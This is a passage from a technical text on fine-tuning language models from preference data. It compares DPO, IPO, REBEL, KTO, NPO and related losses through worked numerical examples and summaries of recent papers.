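When each prompt has several scored answers, the developer also has to decide which ones to compare. Suppose five answers score 0.20, 0.55, 0.70, 0.72 and 0.90.

| Pairing rule | Number of pairs | What the rule discards, besides the sizes of the gaps |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 10 | Nothing |
| Minimum gap of 0.25 | 5 | Every comparison among the top three answers |
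| Top two against bottom two | 4 | The middle answer, and the order within the top two and the bottom two |
| Best against worst | 1 | The three answers in between |

Using all pairs preserves the full order but gives mixed training signals for the middle answers. The answer scoring 0.70, for example, is chosen in two pairs and rejected in two others. No pairing rule can use a prompt whose answers all score the same. *BEACON* (2025), which pairs the best and worst of 16 answers, drops such prompts. Similarly, GRPO gets no training signal from a group with equal rewards.

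Zhou and colleagues had a language model score each search session, paired the top two with the bottom two, and kept a pair only if the chosen session scored higher. DPO on the resulting pairs, about 21,000 in total, raised the trained model's results on six research benchmarks by 1 to 4 percentage points. WebExplorer-8B, a model of the same size trained with reinforcement learning, still did better on three of the six.

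The usual rule is to pair the highest-scoring answer to each prompt with the lowest-scoring one. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, tested this rule on four Llama and Mistral models, using a learned reward model as the score. Performance fluctuated or fell as they went from 5 samples per prompt to 200, even though the best answer gets better with more samples. The rejected answer also gets worse. If scores follow a normal distribution, the lowest of 5 is on average 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of 200 is 2.7 below.

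Xiao and colleagues picked seven points in the distribution of each prompt's scores: the minimum, the maximum, the mean, and one and two standard deviations on either side of the mean. They trained a separate model on each of the 21 possible pairings. Pairing a preferred answer two standard deviations above the mean with a rejected one two standard deviations below it usually worked best. On AlpacaEval 2, which uses a judge model to compare answers with those of a stronger model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained this way won 48.2% of comparisons after an adjustment for length. That was about 3 points more than when it was trained on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. It won only 34.6% when the rejected answer was instead one standard deviation above the mean.

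Training on pairs of the best and worst answers produced the lowest loss, which made the researchers suspect overfitting. When they paired the best answer with an answer scoring two standard deviations above the mean, the loss hardly fell. They recommend pairing the highest-scoring answer from all the samples with the lowest-scoring answer from a random five. With that rule, extra samples did help, up to a point.

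Theoretical work partly supports these choices. *Reveal the Mystery of DPO* (2025) argues that pairs with a large score gap make DPO converge faster, provided that the policy's own probabilities also favour the higher-scoring answer. Faster convergence doesn't guarantee a better final model, so this is compatible with the poor results from the widest gaps. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) explains that the quality of the chosen answer matters because the DPO loss doesn't directly raise the probability of high-scoring answers that are missing from the pairs.

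A minimum gap also protects against errors in the score. Suppose two answers differ in true quality by 0.02, and each score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The scores will put the answers in the wrong order about 39% of the time. With a true difference of 0.25, this happens about once in 5,000 pairs. However, a minimum gap also removes fine distinctions between good answers from training, and these may matter most once the policy is strong.

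### What a label leaves out

A program that always labels the higher-scoring answer as preferred discards the size of the gap between the scores. A pair with scores of 0.70 and 0.72 gets the same label as a pair with scores of 0.20 and 0.90. If a labeller's choices followed the Bradley-Terry model with these scores as rewards, the labeller would pick the better answer with probability 0.505 for the first pair and 0.668 for the second. Over many labels, those frequencies would show how far apart the answers were.

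A developer can restore it by using the Bradley-Terry probability itself as the label, much as Constitutional AI used graded labels. Write $\Delta_\theta$ for the amount by which training has raised the log-odds of the chosen answer over the rejected one:

$$\Delta_\theta = \log \rho_\theta(x,y_w) - \log \rho_\theta(x,y_l)$$

The gap between the two implicit rewards is then $\beta\Delta_\theta$. With a graded label $p$, the DPO loss becomes

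$$-p\,\log\sigma(\beta\Delta_\theta) - (1-p)\,\log\sigma(-\beta\Delta_\theta)$$

which reaches its minimum when $\sigma(\beta\Delta_\theta) = p$. If $p$ comes from the Bradley-Terry formula, this happens when the implicit rewards differ by exactly as much as the scores. The developer still has to choose a scale. If every score were ten times as large, the probabilities for the two pairs would be 0.55 and 0.999.

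Ranking more than two answers still loses the size of the gaps between their scores. Scores of 0, 0.1 and 10 produce the same comparisons as scores of 0, 5 and 10, so comparisons alone cannot distinguish them. A policy that gives the top answer half the time and the bottom answer half the time earns 5 on average in both cases. A policy that always gives the middle answer earns 0.1 in the first case and 5 in the second.

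This matters most when a model can't tell which approach each prompt needs and so has to use the same one for several prompts. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) gives an example with three questions and three strategies, shown here with specific numbers.

| | Strategy A | Strategy B | Strategy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on question 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
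| Score on question 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Score on question 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Total score | 2 | 1 | 2.7 |
| Comparisons won | 4 | 2 | 3 |

Strategy C has the highest total score but doesn't come first on any question. RLHF in this setting favours the strategy that wins the most comparisons, so it selects A.

Zhao and colleagues prove that every method restricted to comparisons has this weakness, even with unlimited and error-free data. If any pretrained model has $m$ strategies and there are many more possible questions than strategies, then on some target the trained model falls short of the best attainable one by a factor that grows at least in proportion to $\sqrt{m}$. This is a worst case, and the loss on ordinary targets may be much smaller. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) also proves that comparisons alone can't always identify the best model, and reports a real DPO run in which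 performance on some of 100 validation examples got steadily worse during training. DPO was trading performance on some prompts for performance on others without any information about how much each was worth.

Zhao and colleagues think that this harms reasoning in particular, because habits such as backtracking, like strategy C, help across many problems but look wasteful on any one that the model could have solved directly. They gave Gemini 2.0 Pro two correct answers to each of 50 mathematics and reasoning questions, one with backtracking and one without. It preferred the direct answer in a large majority of cases. Scoring for correctness alone would have rated the two answers equal and produced no pair.

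A small amount of scored data is enough to undo much of the loss. One known voting rule keeps the shortfall within a constant factor if it has a number of scored examples proportional to $\log^2 m$. This is encouraging for projects that depend on human judgement, where scores are hard to get. But a developer who ranks answers with a program already has a score for every answer and discards it when making the pairs.

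### Labels that never vary

Always choosing the higher score also weakens the KL penalty. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) traced this to the Bradley-Terry model, in which the reward gap equals the log-odds of the choice. The gap is 2.2 if a labeller picks one answer 90% of the time, 4.6 at 99% and 6.9 at 99.9%. If the labeller always picks the same answer, no finite gap is large enough.

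Since the best policy weights answers by $\exp(\text{reward}/\beta)$, an infinite reward gap leaves the rejected answer with zero probability, however large $\beta$ is. Minimising the DPO loss also pushes the gap towards infinity, because the loss keeps falling as the gap grows and has no minimum. For one pair, the loss is 0.31 when the implicit rewards differ by 1, 0.007 at a difference of 5 and 0.00005 at 10. In practice training stops before the gap becomes infinite, but the size of the gap at that point depends on the learning rate and the number of steps as well as on $\beta$.

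Human labels can cause the same problem when there are few of them. If 80% of people prefer one answer and a dataset contains three independent judgements of the pair, all three favour that answer about half the time, and the data look as if nobody disagreed. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF is less vulnerable because developers regularise the reward model and it doesn't fit the labels perfectly, which keeps its rewards finite. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection.

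DPO can also move almost all of the policy's probability to answers that appear nowhere in the data. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) considers a dataset in which no answer appears in more than one pair and a model that can set each answer's probability freely. The DPO loss then approaches its lowest value whenever the rejected answers' probabilities go to zero and the chosen answers keep some probability, however little. A larger $\beta$ may slow this shift, but it doesn't change the end point.

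Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed a remedy called identity preference optimisation (IPO). They first wrote down a more general objective, in which the reward for an answer is the average of some function $\Psi$ of its probability of being preferred to answers from a comparison policy $\mu$. If $\Psi$ is the log-odds and the Bradley-Terry model holds, this gives the same best policy as RLHF and DPO. Log-odds put a lot of weight on near-certain wins: raising a win probability from 98% to 99% counts as much as raising it from 50% to 67%. IPO uses the probability itself, which can't exceed 1. Its best policy is

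$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,P(y \succ \mu \mid x)\Big)$$

where $P(y \succ \mu \mid x)$ is the probability that the labeller prefers $y$ to an answer drawn from $\mu$. For a dataset of pairs, the loss works out as

$$\Big(\Delta_\theta - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

so training aims for a fixed gap and pushes the policy back if it overshoots.

Suppose two answers are equally likely under both $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and $\mu$, and the labeller always prefers the first. The first answer's win probability is 0.75, because half the time it is compared with the second answer and wins, and half the time it is compared with itself, which counts as half a win. The second answer's win probability is 0.25. The optimal IPO policy gives the first answer a probability of $\sigma(0.5/\beta)$, which is 0.51 when $\beta$ is 10, 0.62 when it is 1 and 0.99 when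 it is 0.1. DPO pushes this probability towards 1 for every value of $\beta$.

The researchers confirmed this in simulations with three or four possible answers, but did not test IPO on language models. IPO also does not recover the size of a score gap. With $\beta$ at 0.1, its target is a log-odds increase of 5 for both the pair scoring 0.70 and 0.72 and the pair scoring 0.20 and 0.90.

### Losses that keep the score

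If a program has already scored both answers, training doesn't need labels. DPO fits the gap between the two implicit rewards to a label. Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, fit it directly to the difference between the scores, $s_w - s_l$:

$$\big(\beta\Delta_\theta - (s_w - s_l)\big)^2$$

This loss reaches its minimum at a finite value of $\Delta_\theta$, where the difference in implicit rewards equals the difference in scores. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the target for $\Delta_\theta$ is 0.2 for the pair scoring 0.70 and 0.72, which multiplies the odds by 1.2. For the pair scoring 0.20 and 0.90, the target is 7, which multiplies the odds by about 1,100.

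In each round of REBEL, the current policy $\pi_t$ produces two answers to each prompt and serves as the reference policy. If the regression is exact, the next policy is proportional to $\pi_t(y \mid x)\exp(s(x,y)/\beta)$. Because the reference moves with the policy, the changes accumulate. Three exact rounds with $\beta = 0.3$ produce the same policy as one round with $\beta = 0.1$. A fixed $\beta$ therefore limits the change per round but not the total distance from the original model.

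Gao and colleagues also measured what the score differences contribute. They trained some models to summarise Reddit posts using REBEL and others using a version of DPO. This version sampled new answers in the same way as REBEL, but used only which answer the reward model scored higher, not by how much. GPT-4 compared the summaries with human-written ones. At 1.4 billion parameters, REBEL's summaries won 55.1% of comparisons and DPO's won 47.2%. At 2.8 billion, the figures were 70.2% and 63.1%. These gaps are several times the variation between training runs, though REBEL's models had also moved slightly further from the starting model. The comparison covers one task, small models and a learned score.

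A model that fits the score closely also fits its mistakes. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) notes that the reward function REBEL uses is a noisy proxy for the one behind people's judgements.

Fisch and colleagues use the same squared loss with a fixed reference policy and a fixed set of answers, and call the method reward model distillation. A reward model scores all the answers once before training, and no pair needs a label. They prove that if the answers are diverse enough, minimising this loss gives the same solution as the RLHF objective, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(s(x,y)/\beta)/Z(x)$. They also tried optimising for the worst case over several reward models to guard against errors in any one of them, which amounts to adding another KL term. Results were similar to those of earlier methods with unbiased preference data, but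 distillation did better than both DPO and IPO when the data was deliberately biased.

*Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) brings many of these methods into one framework. Training minimises some measure of distance between the implicit reward gap, $\beta\Delta_\theta$, and the score gap multiplied by an explicit scaling constant, $\eta(s_w - s_l)$. With squared distance and $\eta = 1$, this is the loss used in distillation. If the method instead converts both gaps to Bradley-Terry probabilities and compares those, it is equivalent to DPO with graded labels. In either case, the best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(\eta s(x,y)/\beta)$.

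Sometimes a developer has both a label and a rating, for example a person's choice and a score from GPT-4. Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, propose three ways of using the two together. The simplest, RDPO, adds the rating to the reward behind the labels. If $r$ is that reward and $\hat r$ the rating, the best policy is proportional to

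$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} + \frac{\hat r(x,y)}{\beta_1}\Big)$$

where a smaller $\beta_1$ gives the rating more weight. The loss is DPO's, with $\beta(\hat r_w - \hat r_l)/\beta_1$ subtracted from $\beta\Delta_\theta$ inside the sigmoid. RIPO makes the same change to an IPO-style squared loss, and its minimum for one pair is at

$$\Delta_\theta = \frac{\hat r_w - \hat r_l}{\beta_1} + \frac{1}{2\beta}$$

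The third method, ML-RDPO, adds the DPO loss to the squared regression loss divided by $2V$, where $V$ is the assumed variance of the ratings' errors. It looks for the reward that best explains the labels and ratings together, and its best policy is the usual one for that reward. For a single pair, the minimum satisfies

$$\beta\Delta_\theta = (\hat r_w - \hat r_l) + V\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta_\theta)$$

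so the label pushes the gap somewhat beyond the difference in ratings, and does so most when the ratings are close.

In tests on three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, RDPO had the best average results and ML-RDPO the second best, ahead of methods that used only labels or only ratings. Viano and colleagues also prove that accurate ratings reduce the data needed, since the known guarantees for label-only methods weaken exponentially as the range of rewards widens.

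These benefits depend on the label and the rating carrying different information. ML-RDPO's derivation assumes that their errors are independent, which fails if a program computes a score and then derives the label from it. RDPO has a more serious problem in that case, because when the label never varies, its loss still keeps falling as $\Delta_\theta$ grows. Subtracting a finite rating gap doesn't create a minimum. The table shows where each loss would push $\Delta_\theta$ for a single pair if one score supplied both the label and the rating, with $\beta$ and $\beta_1$ at 0.1 and $V$ and $\eta$ at 1.

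| Loss | Scores 0.70 and 0.72 | Scores 0.20 and 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | No finite value | No finite value |
| IPO | 5 | 5 |
| REBEL, distillation, reward-aware optimisation | 0.2 | 7 |
| RDPO | No finite value | No finite value |
| RIPO | 5.2 | 12 |
| ML-RDPO | 4.2 | 9.7 |

If a developer has only the score, plain regression is the natural choice because it leads to the same best policy as reinforcement learning on that score. The only effect of adding a label derived from the score is to push close answers further apart than their scores justify.

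### Labels without pairs

Some data are verdicts on single answers, such as a user's thumbs up or thumbs down, or a program's pass or fail on the only answer to a prompt. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains on such data directly. It is named after two psychologists who studied how people weigh gains and losses against a reference point.

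KTO compares an answer's implicit reward, $\hat r_\theta(x,y)$, with a baseline $z$, which is $\beta$ times an estimate of how far the policy has moved from the reference policy. The loss is

$$\lambda_D\big(1 - \sigma(\hat r_\theta(x,y) - z)\big) \;\text{ for a good answer,} \qquad \lambda_U\big(1 - \sigma(z - \hat r_\theta(x,y))\big) \;\text{ for a bad one}$$

Training pushes good answers above the baseline and bad ones below it. The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ can correct an imbalance between the number of good and bad answers. In the EGFR experiment, for example, about 9% of the molecules counted as active, so a developer could give each active molecule about ten times the weight of an inactive one and use all 100,000 molecules. Ethayarajh and colleagues reported that KTO matched or exceeded DPO on models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters.

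KTO doesn't need pairs, but its good/bad labels still don't record how good an answer is. The loss also keeps falling as an answer's implicit reward moves further from the baseline in the direction its label indicates, so KTO, like DPO, sets no finite target for the reward. The gradient shrinks for answers far on the wrong side of the baseline, which reduces the influence of mislabelled examples but can also keep the model from learning difficult ones.

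Negative preference optimisation (NPO) needs only rejected examples. Zhang, Lin, Bai and Mei designed it in 2024 to make a model forget selected material, such as private or copyrighted text. The obvious way to do this is to run ordinary training in reverse, lowering the log-probability of the unwanted text. But a log-probability can fall without limit, so the updates never die away and the model soon produces nonsense. NPO keeps the half of the DPO loss that concerns the rejected answer:

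$$-\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\big(-\beta\log\rho_\theta(x,y)\big)$$

Its gradient equals that of reversed training multiplied by $2\rho_\theta^\beta/(1+\rho_\theta^\beta)$. This weight is 1 at the start, when the policy equals the reference policy. With $\beta$ at 0.1, it drops to 0.54 once the text has become $e^{10}$ times less probable, and to 0.09 at $e^{30}$. The update therefore weakens as the text becomes improbable, and it weakens more slowly with a smaller $\beta$.

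Zhang and colleagues reported reasonable results on TOFU, a benchmark that tests whether models can forget facts about invented authors, even when the model had to forget half of its fine-tuning data. Earlier methods had struggled to forget a tenth. The loss is lowest when the unwanted text has zero probability, but it doesn't specify what the model should produce instead, so developers usually add ordinary training on material that the model should keep.

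## When does training on comparisons reach the best policy for the score?

A program that always picks the higher-scoring answer breaks the Bradley-Terry assumption. A developer can restore it by using the Bradley-Terry probability as a graded label, or by drawing each label at random with that probability. DPO's expected loss for a pair is then lowest when the implicit rewards differ by as much as the scores. If this holds for every pair of answers to a prompt, the implicit reward equals the score plus a constant, and the policy is the best one for the KL-penalised score.

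Training on comparisons reaches the best policy for the score only if the model can express that policy, the comparisons cover the answers the new policy will give, and there are enough comparisons to estimate the score gaps. If any of these conditions fails, the trained policy can be worse than the reference policy, even if training minimises the loss exactly.

### Rewards the model can express

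The derivation of DPO assumes that the policy can set the probability of every answer freely. A real language model can't do this, because it has far fewer parameters than there are possible answers. Each setting of its parameters gives one policy and therefore one implicit reward function, and the true score may not match any of these reward functions.

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, worked out where DPO ends up in that case. Among the implicit rewards that the model can express, DPO selects the one that minimises

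$$\sum_{i,j} n_{ij}\; d_{\text{KL}}\big(\sigma(s_i - s_j)\,\|\,\sigma(\hat r_i - \hat r_j)\big)$$

where $n_{ij}$ is the number of comparisons between answers $i$ and $j$, $s$ is the score, $\hat r$ is the implicit reward, and $d_{\text{KL}}$ is the divergence between the true and the predicted choice probabilities for that pair. In geometric terms, DPO projects the true score onto the set of rewards that the model can express. If the score is in that set, every term can be zero and the counts make no difference. Otherwise the result depends on which pairs the developer happened to compare most often.

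The example has one prompt and three answers, with scores of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter, $t$, and gives the answers probabilities proportional to $e^t$, $e^{-t}$ and 1. The reference policy has $t = 0$, so each answer starts with a probability of one third. The table shows which value of $t$ would fit each pair when $\beta$ is 10.

| Pair | Score gap | Implicit reward gap | Value of $t$ that fits |
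|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 minus answer 3 | 1 | $10t$ | 0.10 |
| Answer 2 minus answer 3 | 2 | $-10t$ | −0.20 |
| Answer 1 minus answer 2 | −1 | $20t$ | −0.05 |

No value of $t$ fits all three. If almost all the comparisons are between answers 1 and 3, DPO sets $t$ to about 0.1. This makes the second-best answer the most likely, and the best answer less likely than before training. Reinforcement learning on the same score, with the same policy and the same $\beta$, moves $t$ in the opposite direction.

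| Policy | $t$ | Probabilities of answers 1, 2 and 3 | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 2.00 |
| DPO, mostly answers 1 and 3 | 0.10 | 0.37, 0.30, 0.33 | 1.97 |
| Reinforcement learning | −0.05 | 0.32, 0.35, 0.33 | 2.02 |
| Best policy without the restriction | none | 0.33, 0.37, 0.30 | 2.07 |

The changes are small because $\beta$ is large. With $\beta$ at 1, the same comparisons would move $t$ to 1 and lower the expected score to 1.85. Reinforcement learning can't fall below the reference policy's expected score if it reaches its optimum with an accurate reward. Staying at $t = 0$ gives an expected score of 2 with no penalty, so any policy with a higher objective value must have an expected score above 2.

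A different mix of pairs would help, but more data of the same kind would not, since the example already assumes unlimited comparisons with correct Bradley-Terry labels. If all three pairs are equally common, DPO's $t$ is about −0.04, close to the value from reinforcement learning. It becomes positive only when answers 1 and 3 are compared more than about 3.6 times as often as each of the other two pairs.

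Fitting score gaps directly, as REBEL does, doesn't fully solve the problem either. With only answers 1 and 3 in the data, the squared loss $(10t - 1)^2$ is also lowest at $t = 0.1$. But if both answers in each pair come from the reference policy, the three pairs are equally common in this example, and the squared loss is lowest at $t = -0.05$. This result matches reinforcement learning for small changes to the policy.

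Gopalan and colleagues propose a correction called AuxDPO, which gives each answer in the data an extra adjustable number, $\delta$. The loss for a pair becomes

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\Delta_\theta + \delta_w - \delta_l\big)$$

so the extra numbers can account for the parts of the score that the policy can't express. Without a restriction they could account for all of it, and the policy would learn nothing. AuxDPO therefore restricts them to values that, if treated as rewards, would have no effect on the first step of reinforcement learning.

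In the example, a small increase in $t$ raises the probability of answer 1, lowers that of answer 2 by the same amount and barely affects answer 3. Adding the same amount to the rewards of answers 1 and 2, or any amount to the reward of answer 3, therefore gives no reason to change $t$. The scores split as

$$(2,\,3,\,1) = (-0.5,\,0.5,\,0) + (2.5,\,2.5,\,1)$$

The policy can express the first part by setting $10t = -0.5$, and the $\delta$ values supply the second. AuxDPO then finds $t = -0.05$ for any mix of comparisons that links all three answers.

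The researchers tested AuxDPO on MMLU-Pro, a set of about 12,000 exam questions with ten options each. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on pairs in which the chosen answer was correct and the rejected one wrong. Its accuracy on held-out questions rose from 25.4% to 46.6% with DPO and to 52.0% with AuxDPO. When they trained on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, accuracy was 27.1% with DPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO.

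These gains don't establish that the projection problem was the cause. Gopalan and colleagues note that a dataset usually has far fewer pairs than the model has parameters. A small change to the parameters can then generally fit every pair, so the training pairs alone don't force a compromise like the one in the example. In that case, the restriction on $\delta$ would generally leave only $\delta = 0$, which is ordinary DPO. The version for large models replaces the exact restriction with a penalty, so $\delta$ can still differ from zero, but the theory doesn't explain why that should help. Experiments that trained only a small part of the model, and so limited what it could express, give better support. AuxDPO had a clear advantage over DPO in those experiments. They did not include reinforcement learning on the same data, so the results don't show how close either method came to its optimum.

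### Answers missing from the comparisons

Even if the model can express any policy, the DPO loss contains only the probabilities of answers that appear in the data. In the earlier case, answers A, B and C have reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and $\beta$ is 1. If the data compare only A with B, the loss is lowest when B is 1.63 times as likely as A. A policy can meet this condition whether it gives C a probability of 1% or 99%. The best policy gives C 53%, but the data would be the same if C were the worst answer.

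The KL penalty doesn't determine the probability of C, because DPO never computes the penalty over the answers that the policy would give. It uses the penalty only to derive the form of the implicit reward. In practice, C's probability depends on how the network generalises from the answers in its training data. A learned reward model's score for C also depends on generalisation, whereas a program can score C as soon as the policy produces it.

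Fine-tuning on fixed data can therefore over-optimise: the training objective keeps improving while the answers get worse. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, analyse this with a measure of how well the reference policy's answers cover those of another policy, $\pi$:

$$C^\pi = \sum_y \frac{\pi(y \mid x)^2}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

averaged over prompts. The reference policy itself has a coefficient of 1. In the example with A, B and C, the best policy has a coefficient of 1.75, and a policy that always answers C has a coefficient of 5.

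Ideally, the number of comparisons needed to match a policy would depend only on that policy's own coefficient. Training would then produce a policy at least about as good as any that the data cover. According to earlier work that Huang and colleagues cite, the guarantees for DPO depend instead on the largest coefficient of any policy the model can express. Even one badly covered policy can be a problem, because training may wrongly favour it over better ones.

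Huang and colleagues argue that the KL penalty is too weak to prevent this. If scores run from 0 to $R$, the best policy under a KL penalty may multiply an answer's probability by up to about $\exp(R/\beta)$. With $R$ at 1 and $\beta$ at 0.1, that is a factor of 22,000. Their method, chi-squared preference optimisation, changes one term of the DPO loss, replacing $\log \rho_\theta$ with

$$\rho_\theta + \log \rho_\theta$$

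and limits how large the gap between two implicit rewards can count. The new term corresponds to an additional penalty, the chi-squared divergence, which equals $(C^\pi - 1)/2$. The method therefore charges the policy for poor coverage. An answer's probability can now grow only by a factor of roughly $1 + R/\beta$, or 11 in the same case.

One example in the paper shows the difference. It has four possible answers and 10 comparisons between answers drawn from the reference policy. The model can represent only two reward functions, which disagree about which of two rare answers is the good one. There is a 12% chance that neither rare answer appears in the data. In that case, both reward functions fit the data equally well, and training may settle on the wrong one. The table shows the resulting policies for $\beta = 0.1$.

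| Answer | True score | Mistaken score | Reference policy | DPO | Chi-squared method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common, fair | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.72 |
| Common, bad | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | under 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Rare, good | 1 | 0 | 0.05 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 |
| Rare, bad | 0 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.26 |
| **True expected score** | | | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.36 |

Both methods use the same mistaken score. DPO moves nearly all the probability to a bad answer that never appeared in the data and makes both answers that did appear less likely. The chi-squared method changes the policy less and still improves on the reference policy. A larger $\beta$ also helps DPO here, raising its true expected score to 0.33 at $\beta = 0.5$. But Huang and colleagues extend the example to show that for some problems no value of $\beta$ prevents DPO from failing. Another proposed remedy, adding a term that makes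 the policy imitate the reference policy's answers, also fails.

Their main theorem says that, with a suitable $\beta$ and $n$ comparisons, the method falls short of any policy $\pi$ by at most a constant times

$$V e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi}\,\log(|\Pi|/\epsilon)}{n}}$$

Here $V$ is a limit on the gaps between implicit rewards, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the model can express, and $\epsilon$ is the chance that the guarantee fails. Halving the shortfall takes four times as many comparisons, and matching a policy with twice the coefficient takes twice as many.

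The factor $e^{2R}$ is 7.4 when scores span 1 and about 22,000 when they span 5. It comes from the Bradley-Terry model, in which a wide range of scores makes some labels almost certain. The theorem gives no guarantee if the label never varies.

The theorem also assumes that the model can express the best policy under the combined penalty, so it doesn't address the projection problem. Coverage alone doesn't solve that problem. In Gopalan and colleagues' example, the reference policy gives each answer a probability of one third, so no policy can make any answer more than three times as likely, yet DPO still lowers the expected score.

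Another assumption is that the answers in the data come from the reference policy. Public datasets often break it. UltraFeedback, for example, includes answers from GPT-4, whose probabilities outside developers can't see. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement with a method called PEPO. It splits the comparisons into separate subsets and trains a version of the model on each, using a modified DPO loss and small sets of added parameters. PEPO then puts the versions' probabilities on a common scale and takes the lowest one for each possible answer, so an answer becomes likely only if every version gives it a high probability.

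PEPO cannot add up these lowest values over every possible answer, so it draws an answer from one version and keeps it with a probability equal to the lowest value divided by that version's own. If it rejects the answer, it draws again. Leaving aside the adjustment, if the version that drew the answer gave it a probability of 0.4 and the lowest value is 0.1, PEPO keeps the answer a quarter of the time. Prompts on which the versions disagree therefore take longer to answer.

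Barla and colleagues prove that the number of comparisons PEPO needs depends on the coverage of the policy to be matched, not that of the worst-covered policy. The proof applies when there are finitely many prompts and answers and the model can set each probability freely, so it too assumes no limits on what a model can express. They report that PEPO improved on DPO for three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and one of 34 billion.

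A developer whose score comes from a program can also generate more answers and score them. Whether the model being trained should generate those answers is a separate, largely experimental question.

### A reference policy that favours the worse answer

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, claim that there is another condition. Let $L_\pi$ be the log of the probability that a policy gives the better answer, minus the log of the probability it gives the worse one. From the formula for the best policy, the optimum of reinforcement learning has

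$$L_{\pi^*} = L_{\text{ref}} + \frac{s_w - s_l}{\beta}$$

If the reference policy favours the worse answer strongly enough, $L_{\pi^*}$ is negative and the best policy still favours that answer. Yang and colleagues claim that DPO and RLHF have equivalent objectives if and only if this never happens, meaning $L_{\text{ref}} > -(s_w - s_l)/\beta$ for every pair in the data.

The derivation of DPO doesn't depend on this condition. It substitutes one expression for the difference between two rewards, which is valid whether $L_{\pi^*}$ is positive or negative. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this in an appendix, where they say that the condition concerns the equivalence of the objectives.

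Their proof doesn't establish that either. To show that the methods differ when the condition fails, they start from the optimum of reinforcement learning and shift a little probability from the rejected answer to the chosen one. This lowers the DPO loss, so the starting point wasn't its minimum. But they calculate the loss as if the pair always had the same label, and in that case the loss falls whenever the chosen answer gains probability relative to the rejected one, whatever the reference policy. The same step would wrongly imply that the methods differ even when the condition holds. The proof of the opposite direction makes a different assumption, that labels vary as the Bradley-Terry model predicts.

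A numerical example separates the two issues. Let the score gap be 1 and $\beta$ be 0.5, so the condition becomes $L_{\text{ref}} > -2$. The table shows $L_\pi$ at the optimum of each method.

| $L_{\text{ref}}$ | Does the condition hold? | Reinforcement learning | DPO, Bradley-Terry labels | DPO, label never varies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | No | −1 | −1 | No finite value |
| 3 | Yes | 5 | 5 | No finite value |

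DPO matches reinforcement learning in both rows when the labels are Bradley-Terry, and differs from it in both when the labels never vary. The difference therefore comes from the fixed labels, not from the condition on the reference policy.

In the first row, reinforcement learning also leaves the worse answer more likely than the better one, although the better answer's share of their combined probability rises from 5% to 27%. Yang and colleagues agree that RLHF behaves this way and call it the optimal trade-off between reward and the KL penalty. A developer who wants the better answer to be the more likely of the two can lower $\beta$. Any value below one third would be enough here, and at 0.25 the optimum of $L_\pi$ is 1.

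Their measurements do suggest a practical difficulty. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with $\beta$ at 0.1, 45.5% of the pairs in a public dataset failed the condition. The average of $(s_w - s_l)/\beta$ was only 0.20, while $L_{\text{ref}}$ had a standard deviation of 46.7. A spread that large is unsurprising for whole answers, because differences in length or wording can easily outweigh differences in quality. The average score gap was also only 0.02, so a Bradley-Terry labeller would choose the better answer only about 50.5% of the time, and the KL-penalised objective itself requires very little change on a typical pair.

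DPO can also be slow to reverse a strong initial preference. The weight on a pair shrinks as the implicit reward gap grows, even while the worse answer is still more likely. With $\beta$ at 0.1 and $L_{\text{ref}}$ at −46.7, the weight falls from 0.5 at the start to 0.009 by the time the two answers are equally likely. Training that stops early may not reach that point, even though the loss fell throughout.

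Yang and colleagues propose Constrained Preference Optimization (CPO), which adds a reward for making $L_\pi$ larger. In the loss, this becomes a margin that they subtract from the implicit reward gap:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\Delta_\theta - m\big), \qquad m = \gamma\left(\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} + \frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength. The margin keeps the weight on a pair high for longer. With Bradley-Terry labels it also moves the minimum, so that the implicit reward gap equals the score gap plus $m$. In the first row of the table, a margin of 1 would change the optimum of $L_\pi$ from −1 to 1. CPO therefore optimises a different objective from the KL-penalised score. If the label never varies, the loss still has no finite minimum.

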